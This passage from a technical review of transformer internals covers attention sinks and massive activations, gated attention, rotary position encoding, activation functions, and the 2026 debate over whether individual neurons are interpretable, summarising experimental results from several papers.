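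The mean vector length is also unreliable. If 99 tokens have vectors of length 10 and one has length 1,000, the mean length is 19.9 and the median is 10. A steering strength set as a fraction of the mean would be about twice as strong as intended for the ordinary tokens. The long vector also accounts for 99% of the total squared length, which matters for an SAE trained to minimize squared error.

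### Sinks without spikes, and spikes without sinks

Sun and colleagues tested the causes by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but their listed step count and batch size multiply to 10 billion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token passage receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

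| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm with SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input norms only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| GELU feed-forward block | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

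Changing the normalization removed most of the spike but left the attention sinks. The output norms in sandwich normalization prevent the sudden jump. With DynamicTanh, a large value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others, so a spike no longer produces a constant vector. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as a sink, so that token's key must stand out for another reason.

The feed-forward results show that the SwiGLU amplifier makes spikes efficiently but is not necessary for them. GELU, which multiplies no projections together, produced a spike almost as large. The models with linear blocks or only attention layers built up smaller spikes over several layers. The paper reports one result per design, with no spread across random seeds. The largest differences in spike size are probably reliable, but differences of a few points in sink ratio may be noise.

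Sinks depend more on the size of the attention heads. With 32 heads, the sink ratio rose from 4.1% for 8-dimensional heads to 46.0% for 128-dimensional ones. The total width mattered less than how the model divided it. At the same total width, the ratio was 11.0% with 512 small heads and 52.1% with 16 large ones. Sun and colleagues explain that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key well apart from ordinary keys.

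Spikes can also occur with few sinks. When the training loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096 of each text, the largest spike grew to 38,470 while the sink ratio fell to 13.0%, and perplexity matched the baseline. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. But they measured the ratio on 64-token passages, and the training loss had not covered such early positions. The models' attention might look different later in a long text.

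### Gated attention and learned sinks

If heads use sinks to produce almost no output, giving them a direct way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output y by a gate:

y' = y ⊙ σ(xW_g)

The model computes the gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current token's normalized vector x. Where these numbers are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights.

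They trained 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token, on 400 billion tokens. The table's activation column averages the largest value in each layer, so its figures are not comparable with the spikes Sun and colleagues measured.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation (layer average) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
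| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On head output, one number per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On head output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| On head output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values, before attention mixes them | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On head output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On head output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

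The gate's effect depends heavily on its design. A gate whose value could not fall below 0.5 left the sinks almost unchanged. A gate applied to the values removed most of the large activations but left many of the sinks, as sandwich normalization did. Only gates that differed between heads, depended on the current token and could nearly close removed both. In the most effective version, the average gate value was 0.116, so the gates were nearly closed most of the time.

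Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models. A gate computed from the current vector reduced the sink ratio to 4.5% and the largest spike to 202. When the gate depended only on the token's position, the figures were 41.1% and 1,755. Two groups got similar results from controlled training runs with different designs and data, so this is some of the strongest evidence that an architectural choice changes activations.

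Gates also change how attention outputs vary across directions. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, compared attention outputs before and after the gate in a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the gate, the variation across a text's tokens was spread over more directions. When each coordinate was standardized, directions closely aligned with the sinks kept 74% of their variance, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. Without standardization, the gate shrank both groups about equally, so the selective effect is in the pattern across tokens, not the raw size.

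OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a different remedy, which is to build the sink into the softmax. For a learned number b, the attention weights become

a_ij = exp(score_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(score_ik))

With b = 5 and ten tokens that each score 0, the tokens together receive 6% of the attention, the same share as in the earlier example, but the other 94% does not have to go to a real token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS accordingly has neither attention sinks nor massive activations among its real tokens.

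The usual sink statistics can be misleading in such a model, because the attention weights on real tokens no longer add up to one. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) uses a different sink measure for GPT-OSS. It also treats Qwen3.6 as a special case, because that model has no single layer at which sinks form and then persist.

### Are the spikes a side effect or a necessity?

Sun and colleagues see the link between spikes and sinks as a side effect of pre-norm design. Their main argument is that one can suppress either without making the model worse at predicting text.

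Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that models need large values to rescale the other coordinates during normalization. Changing the first coordinate of (100, 1, 1, 1) from 100 to 10 raises the other three normalized coordinates from 0.02 to about 0.2, so a model can scale the rest of a vector up or down by changing one coordinate. The learned gains are consistent with this. In one of their models, most gains were near 1, but a coordinate with persistently large values had a gain as low as 0.004, so later weights received little of the large value itself.

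That coordinate is what the paper calls a residual sink, a fixed coordinate that is large at almost every token. Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, and removing them does not necessarily remove residual sinks. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, has no prominent massive activations, but its coordinate 1,572 is larger than the others across tokens. GPT-OSS also has residual sinks. Excluding the first token or the delimiters would not remove this distortion from a cosine similarity.

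To test whether the large values are necessary, the researchers capped them while training 2-billion-parameter models. Training failed with a cap of 100 and succeeded with a cap of 1,000, though the final loss was 0.006 higher. A model with gated attention finished training even with a cap of 10, and its loss was 0.003 higher. So an ordinary model seems to depend on its large values, and a gate removes most of that dependence. Both differences in loss are small enough that a change of random seed might account for them.

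The two groups' results differ most clearly on DynamicTanh. It matched the baseline in Sun and colleagues' experiments but raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216 in the 2-billion-parameter models. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both DynamicTanh and the baseline, whereas in the 2-billion-parameter models the RMSNorm baseline used 0.0043 and DynamicTanh trained successfully only at 0.0005. Rescaling might therefore matter mostly because it allows faster training, although neither paper tests this directly.

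Qiu and colleagues also found two ways to get the benefits of rescaling with smaller activations. Both start from a model with gated attention whose largest activation was 2,800. Adding another gate after each RMSNorm reduced that value to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. Adding a learned scale in front of each RMSNorm reduced it to 640, because the scale can enlarge a chosen coordinate just before the norm. The learned scale mostly moves the extreme values from the activations into the weights. The model still produces large values when it applies the scale, so someone who examined only the residual stream would wrongly conclude that it had largely stopped using them.

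### Spikes as a brake on gradients

Neither account fully explains why spikes become so large. Once the spike dominates the vector, doubling it barely changes what the next block receives. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in the backward pass, the part of training that computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. These responses are gradients. If token t gives token s the attention weight a_ts, the gradient for the value vector of s is

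gradient(v_s) = Σ_t a_ts g_t

where g_t is the gradient for the head's output at token t. A sink therefore collects gradients from every token that attends to it. If 1,000 tokens each give it half their attention and their gradients point the same way, it receives 500 times the gradient of one output. Across several released and newly trained models, Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the other early tokens.

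RMSNorm divides by the vector's length in the forward pass, so it also scales gradients down by that length in the backward pass. Doubling a massive activation therefore roughly halves the gradient that the norm passes into the residual stream. Chen and colleagues propose that massive activations grow because they dampen the excess gradient at the attention sink.

They tested this by reducing the gradients that flow back through the value vectors in models they trained themselves. Massive activations shrank, but the attention sinks remained. The same happened in a control that changed only the backward pass, which rules out the possibility that a change in how the model computes its outputs made the massive activations unnecessary.

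Some results from the other papers fit this explanation. Gating the values also weakens the gradients that flow back through them, which may be why it shrank the large activations more than the sinks. The models trained only on long-range prediction are harder to explain, because their spikes grew tenfold as their sinks seemed to disappear. Something other than gradients collecting at a sink must have driven that growth, unless the sinks were still present but only beyond the first 64 tokens.

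The side-effect, rescaling and gradient explanations are also more compatible than they seem. A model could develop spikes because they dampen gradients during training, then come to depend on them for rescaling. Evidence that a different architecture works without spikes would not contradict either the gradient or the rescaling explanation.

### How spikes form during training

McClendon and colleagues followed spikes through training in small models of their own and in the Pythia family. Three runs of Pythia-410m with different seeds had no top-three spike coordinates in common. The largest spike was in coordinate 357 in one run, 110 in another and 424 in the third. In the run they followed in detail, the final top three coordinates were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. A list of coordinates to exclude when analyzing one trained model therefore cannot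 be reused on another, even one with the same architecture and data.

The size of a spike depends strongly on weight decay, the part of the training rule that continually shrinks the weights. In the researchers' 51-million-parameter model, the peak size varied roughly as 1/√λ, where λ here is the strength of the decay, so making the decay four times stronger would roughly halve the peak. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter baseline, the largest spike was similarly smaller with weight decay (3,818) than without it (12,275). Doubling the number of training tokens reduced the spike to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3%. Two released models with the same architecture can therefore have very different spikes because of training settings that their developers may not have published.

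The same study tested the gradient explanation by switching off individual large coordinates and measuring the gradient at the sink. The gradient multiplied by the root-mean-square size of the token's vector stayed nearly constant, at 0.89 to 0.95. This suggests that the vector's overall size matters, rather than any single coordinate. The test was mild, though, because switching off the largest coordinate changed the overall size by only about 5%.

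### Do newer designs remove sinks in long texts?

Qiu and colleagues tested their gated models, which lack attention sinks, on RULER, a benchmark of tasks such as finding facts in long texts. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the gated and ordinary models scored almost the same at that length, 79.8 and 79.5, so sinks did little harm within the trained length. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their position encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7.

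Spikes are smaller but still present in hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with linear attention that keeps a fixed-size state. In the 2-billion-parameter experiments, the largest activation was 6,000 with full attention, 1,800 in a hybrid and 510 with linear attention alone. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that in hybrids, the token with the largest activation changes more often from layer to layer, and sink tokens less reliably have the largest activations. Looking for the longest vectors could therefore identify the wrong tokens as sinks.

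Nobody has yet shown what happens to attention sinks at a million tokens, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026). Kimi K3, an open-weight model with an advertised context window of a million tokens, combines 69 linear-attention layers with 24 gated global-attention layers. Its technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or massive activations.

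Rizwan and colleagues' own experiments used models with about 1 million parameters and texts of at most 768 tokens, so they cannot settle the question either. Adding a gate reduced average attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%. Across three seeds, the ungated model's figure ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, probably because training was so short. A model with gated attention can therefore still have sinks.

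The experiments also show why a raw percentage is a poor way to compare sinks at different text lengths. In the ungated model, the first token's share of attention rose from about 30 times an equal share in texts of 96 tokens to about 97 times in texts of 768, even though its raw percentage fell from 31.6% to 12.6%.

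## Position encoding: where a model keeps word order

The attention formula has no term for word order, so reordering the earlier tokens doesn't change each one's score. Developers therefore supply position separately, at a point in the network that varies between models.

| Scheme | Formula | Where position enters |
|---|---|---|
| Added vectors (GPT-2) | h_i = e_i + p_i | Residual stream, before the first block |
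| ALiBi | score = q_i · k_j / √d − s(i − j) | Attention scores |
| Rotary position embedding, RoPE (Llama) | score = (R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j) / √d | Queries and keys |
| No encoding | score = q_i · k_j / √d | Nowhere explicitly |

Here e_i is the embedding of the token at position i, p_i is a vector for that position, s is a fixed slope and R_i is a rotation. RoPE is now the default, as *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) notes.

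### GPT-2's helix

GPT-2 learned 1,024 position vectors, one for each place in its context window. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that in GPT-2 Small, three directions in the 768-dimensional space hold about 90% of the variance of these vectors, and that the positions form a helix within those directions. Of the nine GPT-2 models compared, all but GPT-2 XL had a clear helix. Token embeddings lie mostly outside the three directions, so adding a token's embedding to its position vector mixes word identity and position only slightly.

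The helix persists into the middle layers. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) found it there by averaging GPT-2's activations over many texts and several layers. Any tool attached to the residual stream can pick it up. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (2024) studies a sparse autoencoder trained on the sum of GPT-2 Small's token and position vectors. Some of its dictionary features represent position.

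### How RoPE rotates queries and keys

RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream. It divides each head's query and key into pairs of coordinates, and at position m it turns pair number i by the angle mθ_i:

(x, y) → (x cos mθ_i − y sin mθ_i, x sin mθ_i + y cos mθ_i), with θ_i = c^(−2i/r)

Here r is the number of coordinates that rotate, and c is a constant, often 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian (57°) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. Some models rotate only some of each head's coordinates. Phi-1, for example, rotates 32 of 64.

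Position affects the score only through relative distance, because a dot product depends on the two vectors' lengths and the angle between them. Turning the query by mθ and the key by nθ changes that angle by (m − n)θ without changing their lengths. In matrix form, (R_m q) · (R_n k) = qᵀR_mᵀR_n k = qᵀR_(n−m) k, since transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation.

For example, suppose one pair of coordinates rotates by θ = 60° per position, and the unrotated query and key are (2, 0) and (1, 0). A query at position 5 turns by 300° to (1, −1.73) and a key at position 3 turns by 180° to (−1, 0), so their dot product is −1. If both move two positions earlier, the query at position 3 becomes (−2, 0) and the key at position 1 becomes (0.5, 0.87), and their dot product is still −1.

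A head can use this to find the previous token. If its keys already point 60° ahead of its queries, as (0.5, 0.87) does, the product reaches its maximum of 2 at a distance of one. But it also reaches 2 at a distance of seven, because six steps make a full turn.

### Large values in the slow pairs

Trained models seem to avoid this repetition by using pairs that turn too slowly to repeat. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) examined Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, all released in 2023 or 2024, and found the largest query and key values concentrated in pairs that complete less than one turn within the context length.

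In one Phi-1 head, a slow pair contributes about −35 to the unscaled score at distance zero and an even lower value at most other distances. At short range this contribution is nearly constant, and softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so the pair has almost no effect. Farther away, it lowers the scores of tokens that the faster pairs would otherwise raise again. The pair also helps create attention sinks, since only two of more than 800 keys pointed the same way as that head's queries.

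Jonasson calls a pair a rotary offset feature if its contribution is lower at every distance up to the context length p_max than at distance zero. For an average query and an average key, the contribution at distance p is A cos(φ − θp), where A is the product of their lengths and φ is the anticlockwise angle from the query to the key. The definition then requires

θ < 2π / p_max and φ > π + p_max θ / 2

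Under the first bound, the pair must not complete a full turn, because its contribution would then be back at its starting value. For the second bound, the contribution can fall at first only if φ is more than 180°. It returns to its starting value after a turn of 2φ − 2π, so the total turn, p_max θ, must be smaller than that.

The frequency bound predicts the large pairs well. Llama 2 7B has 64 pairs per head and a context length of 4,096, so only the slowest 18 pairs qualify. Those 18 accounted for at least 95% of the key pairs that Jonasson counted as outliers, and the bound captured at least 92% in all three models. The angle bound is rougher. With a mid-range outlier cutoff, it captured 94% in Phi-1, 79% in Llama 2 and 68% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Relaxing the bound by 0.1 radians raised all three figures to 94% or more.

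These outliers are in the queries and keys, so they directly affect a probe or sparse autoencoder fitted to keys, but not a probe fitted to the residual stream. A list of outlier coordinates from one model will not apply to another, because the cutoff in the formula changes with context length and c, and because models store the coordinates in different orders. Common implementations pair coordinate i with coordinate i + r/2, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite pairs neighbours. Results also depend on whether the software records keys before or after the rotation, since the rotation gives the same content a different direction at every position.

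### Dimensions that long-distance retrieval barely uses

The fast pairs have the opposite problem. If the relevant fact may be 50 or 5,000 tokens back, a fast pair could be at any angle when the head compares query and key, so it can't reliably raise the score. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested this first in a toy experiment, training a single attention head to retrieve values by key with and without RoPE. Only the version with RoPE learned small weights for the fast dimensions, and removing those dimensions hardly changed its loss.

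They then gave three released models 20 documents and a question that one of the documents answered. In heads that attend strongly to the documents, they masked either the 32 fastest or the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions.

| Model | Accuracy, no masking | Fastest 32 masked | Slowest 32 masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7% | 56.5% | 0.6% |

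The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the slow dimensions tend to hold the largest values, so masking them removes more of the score whatever they encode. But this doesn't affect the middle column, which shows that these heads work about as well with a quarter of their dimensions masked. The fast pairs are useful elsewhere. In Phi-1, Jonasson found heads whose fastest pair has just the angle needed to favour the previous token.

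*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found a similar split in a toy model, where features that mattered at any distance were stored in the slower-rotating pairs and position-sensitive features in the fastest. So RoPE influences which coordinates within a head hold content.

### How position gets back into the residual stream

A language model can compute position without a position encoding, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention equally over those tokens, the first token gets a quarter of the attention at position 4 and a hundredth at position 100. If the first token's value vector is distinctive, the head's output therefore reveals the position. In 2022, *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* probed 1.3-billion-parameter models and recovered position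 from one with no encoding about as well as from one with learned position vectors.

An explicit position encoding still helps training. In a comparison on 16 billion tokens, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) found that a model with RoPE had a lower loss throughout training than a model with no position encoding.

RoPE models can use the same route. Researchers look for the resulting position information by averaging the activations at each position over many texts, which cancels most of the content. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) extracted position vectors this way from versions of TinyLlama with RoPE, ALiBi and no encoding. When Ning and colleagues averaged LLaMA-7B's activations, the averages for early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of averages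 for later positions. They could not tell whether RoPE caused the pattern or whether attention outputs become more alike as they average over more tokens.

The most detailed study of position in the residual stream concerns characters instead of tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, although its input contains only token IDs.

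Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, an example of a feature manifold, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variance. A linear probe after layer 1 still predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so high probe accuracy does not show that one direction encodes the count. Ten dictionary features covered the curve in overlapping stretches, each active for a range of counts. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the edit was limited to the six dimensions.

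Normalization is one reason for a model to represent counts along a curve. Along a straight ray, larger counts would have longer vectors, and the next block's norm would remove most of the difference in length. A curve can keep the counts apart while their vectors stay about the same length. That may also be why GPT-2's position vectors form a helix, which Yedidia left unexplained.

The curve also makes it easy to compare the character count with the line width. Certain attention heads rotate the character counts until each one lines up with a slightly larger line width. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the two sets of probe vectors never exceeds about 0.25, but inside such a head it comes close to 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break just before the line is full. The curve makes steering harder, because adding more and more of the probe's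 single direction would move the activation off the curve and could produce one that corresponds to no count.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's architecture is not public, so this study alone can't show what RoPE models do. Gemma 3 4B does use RoPE, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar spiral there, though only around layers 18 to 22, much later than in Haiku. The same dimensions affected predictions more in layers 0 to 5, where the averages still looked like a compressed line. A researcher who looks for the clearest shape could therefore choose the wrong layers. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the spiral's later appearance to position encoding.

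### Controlled comparisons of position schemes

Few experiments change only a model's position encoding and then examine its internal representations, and most of those are tiny. Others, such as *LeRoPE* (2026), which makes RoPE's frequencies learnable, focus on loss.

*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained six-layer models with six position schemes, using five seeds for each. One task was to report the distance between two marked words in a random sequence. The RoPE model reached 92.6% accuracy, compared with 3.5% for the model with no encoding. In the RoPE model, one first-layer head did nearly all the positional processing, and switching it off cut accuracy by about 60%. Combining rotated and unrotated dimensions in every head, as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention does, spread this processing across heads again and kept accuracy at 88.3%.

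Gu and colleagues also tested whether models keep using added position vectors. In the model with absolute positions, subtracting those vectors at any layer did more damage than subtracting random vectors of the same length. In a hybrid with both added vectors and RoPE, the difference vanished after layer 2. They conclude that RoPE suppresses position directions in the activations, but their test is narrower than that conclusion. It removes only the original vectors, so it would miss position information that later layers had written in other directions.

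*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) studies previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. These heads supply the information for induction, in which a model that has read "A B" predicts B when A comes up again. For each head, Li combined the query and key weights into one matrix M, so that without RoPE the attention score is x_iᵀMx_j. Li then used the imaginary share of M's eigenvalues to measure how far M acts like a rotation.

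In three released RoPE models, the strongest previous-token heads typically ranked between the 79th and 89th percentiles of their model's heads on this measure. In three models with learned positions and one with ALiBi, they ranked between the 14th and 26th. These ranges are far apart, but the comparison covers only seven models, which also differ in data and size. Removing the directional part of the rotation from a single head in Pythia-410m raised the loss on an induction task from 0.52 to 2.24, so at least that head depends on it.

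Li's controlled runs used two-layer models with five seeds per design. Models with absolute positions learned induction after 600 steps and RoPE models after about 940. When Li penalized the kind of matrix each design normally used, learning took longer but always succeeded. But the small models do not reproduce the split between released models. The quickest solution for small models with absolute positions was strongly asymmetric, whereas released models with absolute positions ended up with more symmetric matrices. Position encoding seems to affect which solution a model finds first, and long training can apparently change that solution.

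*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) also found weaker previous-token and induction heads after switching small models from absolute positions to RoPE, mainly when the training data were simple. But in a counting experiment in *Contextual Counting* (2024), the best RoPE model and the best model without a position encoding had learned identical circuits, which is a reason for caution about such differences.

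The closest evidence on how position encoding affects what probes and sparse autoencoders find comes from image models. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) found that models with additive position embeddings keep row and column coordinates in the residual stream. Removing the autoencoder features for rows weakened the row readout but left the column readout much the same. RoPE models instead rebuilt position through attention. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent comparison on a large language model trained twice, once with each scheme.

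### Which tools are exposed

Analyses of attention heads depend most directly on the position encoding. With additive position embeddings, a single matrix M gives a head's score for any two activations, whereas under RoPE the matrix changes with the distance between them. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) separates a head's preference for certain positions from its preference for certain content. It explains that RoPE complicates this separation because, even with a fixed query, the ratio of attention between two tokens can depend on their positions. Li warns that the rotation measure, which can flag positional heads in RoPE models from the weights alone, is misleading as an overall statistic under other encodings.

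Circuits found in GPT-2 need new tests in RoPE models for the same reason. Researchers can check how GPT-2 uses position by editing its position vectors, but a RoPE model has none to edit. The image-model study changed only the rotations, which removes position information from a head without changing the rest of its computation.

Text length can also cause a less obvious problem for probes. In GPT-2, a probe's score splits into w · c_i + w · p_i, where p_i is the position vector and c_i is the rest of the activation. If every training example ends near position 20, the probe's offset can absorb w · p_20, but at position 900 the second term may be quite different and shift the score even if the text's meaning is the same. LLaMA-7B's tail of early positions suggests that a similar shift could affect RoPE models. Ning and colleagues did not fit any probes, so the size of the effect is unknown.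 Testing a probe on the same passages with varying amounts of unrelated text in front would help measure it.

Probes refitted on each model may be less sensitive to the position-encoding scheme. Vigneaux and colleagues found much the same pattern with their grammar probes in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to its token embeddings, and in GPT-J, which uses RoPE.

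## Activation functions and optimizers: which axes carry meaning

Rotary position embedding creates special axes inside attention heads. In feed-forward blocks the activation function does so, because it acts on each neuron separately.

A function treats all directions alike if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way: f(Rx) = R f(x) for every rotation R. ReLU does not have this property. It leaves (3, 4) unchanged, but it maps (−4, 3), which is the same vector rotated by 90°, to (0, 3).

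A function that changes only a vector's length passes. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, gives the general form

f(x) = σ(‖x‖) · x / ‖x‖

where σ can be any function of one number. Suppose σ subtracts 1 from the length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it shrinks to (2.4, 3.2). Its rotated version, (−4, 3), shrinks to (−3.2, 2.4), and turning that back gives (2.4, 3.2), the same answer. RMSNorm without gains also has this form, with σ equal to the constant √d.

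In a network built from such functions, what an individual neuron represents can change without changing the function the network computes. Bird factors a middle layer's weight matrix as W = RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal, and then absorbs R and Q into the neighbouring layers. Each neuron in the middle layer now connects to just one neuron in the next, and any labels given to the neurons beforehand would have to be redone. Bird derives this for simple multilayer networks, not transformers.

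With ReLU, neurons can only be reordered or rescaled by positive factors without changing the network's output, and neither change would alter which features the neurons represent. ReLU can therefore favor features that line up with individual neurons in feed-forward blocks. If a neuron represents one feature, a negative bias followed by ReLU can filter out weak interference from other features. If a feature is spread thinly over many neurons, the same filter may remove it too. No activation function acts directly on the residual stream, so features there need not line up with its coordinates.

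### A controlled test with autoencoders

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested whether the activation function alone can produce this alignment. Bird used autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, because a classifier's output layer has one axis per class and could itself cause alignment. Some of the autoencoders applied tanh to each coordinate, and others used the length-only version, tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖. The two functions agree on vectors that lie along an axis and differ on all others. Bird also removed special directions from the rest of the network.

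Bird projected the activations onto planes tied to the special axes, keeping the angle and length of each vector. With ordinary tanh, the activations formed clusters arranged around the axes, even though the underlying data varied almost continuously, while with the length-only version they remained continuous. Variants of Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, showed the same contrast. In Bird's earlier experiments, rotating the activation function's axes moved the clusters with them.

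So an element-wise function is enough to create axis-aligned structure in a simple network. The experiment can't show how much of the axis-aligned structure in a large language model comes from such functions, because a transformer has several other possible sources of it. In a preliminary result, Bird also found that clustering was associated with worse reconstruction.

### What each activation function lets an analyst read

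In the table, w is the fixed vector that a neuron's activation multiplies, u is the neuron's input, v is a gated neuron's second input, and Φ(u) is the share of a standard normal distribution below u.

| Function | Activation | What an analyst can read |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, u) | The neuron is exactly off for negative u, and otherwise adds a positive multiple of w |
| GELU | u · Φ(u) | The neuron is rarely exactly off and can add a little of −w, since the activation dips to −0.17 |
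| SwiGLU | SiLU(u) · v | The neuron can add a lot of w or of −w, so each sign needs its own description |
| Bilinear | u · v | Each output is a quadratic function of the block's input, which the weights give directly |

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a SwiGLU model, shows why the sign matters. Shone and Dunlap found that it adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes −w. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

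Bilinear layers leave out the curved function and simply multiply the two inputs. If neuron i has input weights a_i and b_i and writes to output coordinate k with weight c_ki, then

y_k = Σ_i c_ki (a_i · x)(b_i · x) = Σ_m λ_m (e_m · x)²

The second form comes from collecting the weights into one symmetric matrix and finding its eigenvectors e_m and eigenvalues λ_m. An analyst can then list the input directions that raise or lower an output without running any text through the model. Individual neurons matter less, because different sets of them can compute the same function. For example, x_1x_2 equals ((x_1 + x_2)² − (x_1 − x_2)²)/4, so one bilinear neuron can replace two others. SwiGLU is nearly quadratic when its gate inputs are large and positive, and this is also how it produces the spikes in the residual stream.

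In 2022, Anthropic tried to design an activation function that would make neurons easier to interpret. Its softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each coordinate by its softmax weight, so SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x). This favours vectors that lie along an axis. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU shrinks the first to about 3.8 and the second to 1.

In a controlled comparison, changing a language model's activation function to SoLU raised the share of neurons with a readily interpretable pattern from 35% to 60%, judged by whether a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for the neuron. To preserve the model's performance, Anthropic had to add a LayerNorm after SoLU, which can enlarge small activations again. Some features may therefore have become harder to find because they were spread over many neurons as small activations.

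### The 2026 dispute about neurons

By then most researchers thought that ordinary neurons were too polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated things) to study directly. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay gives a very different figure for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Preliminary audits looked separately at the positive and negative sides (poles) of each neuron's activation. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks much of the apparent mixing arises as a neuron's job expands to include related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

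Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on judgement, particularly about how weak an activation can be and still count, and what counts as a single function. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool assigned this neuron unrelated functions because it used only the preceding text, and so did not pick up that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

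Shone and Dunlap's November post supports the use of neurons but addresses a narrower question. They found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at the same moment, which still allows a neuron to have different uses in different contexts, as the one for "John" does. Their finding is therefore more compatible than it sounds with *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, three months earlier. That paper described neurons as polysemantic because each contributes to several features, depending on context.

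In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how few neurons the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs at once. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts (feed-forward networks) selected for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons were still polysemantic.

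The 92.2% excludes the shared expert, which processes every token and which the experiment left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% if all neurons are ranked together. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts the tokens before they reach each expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6, where routing depends much less on token identity.

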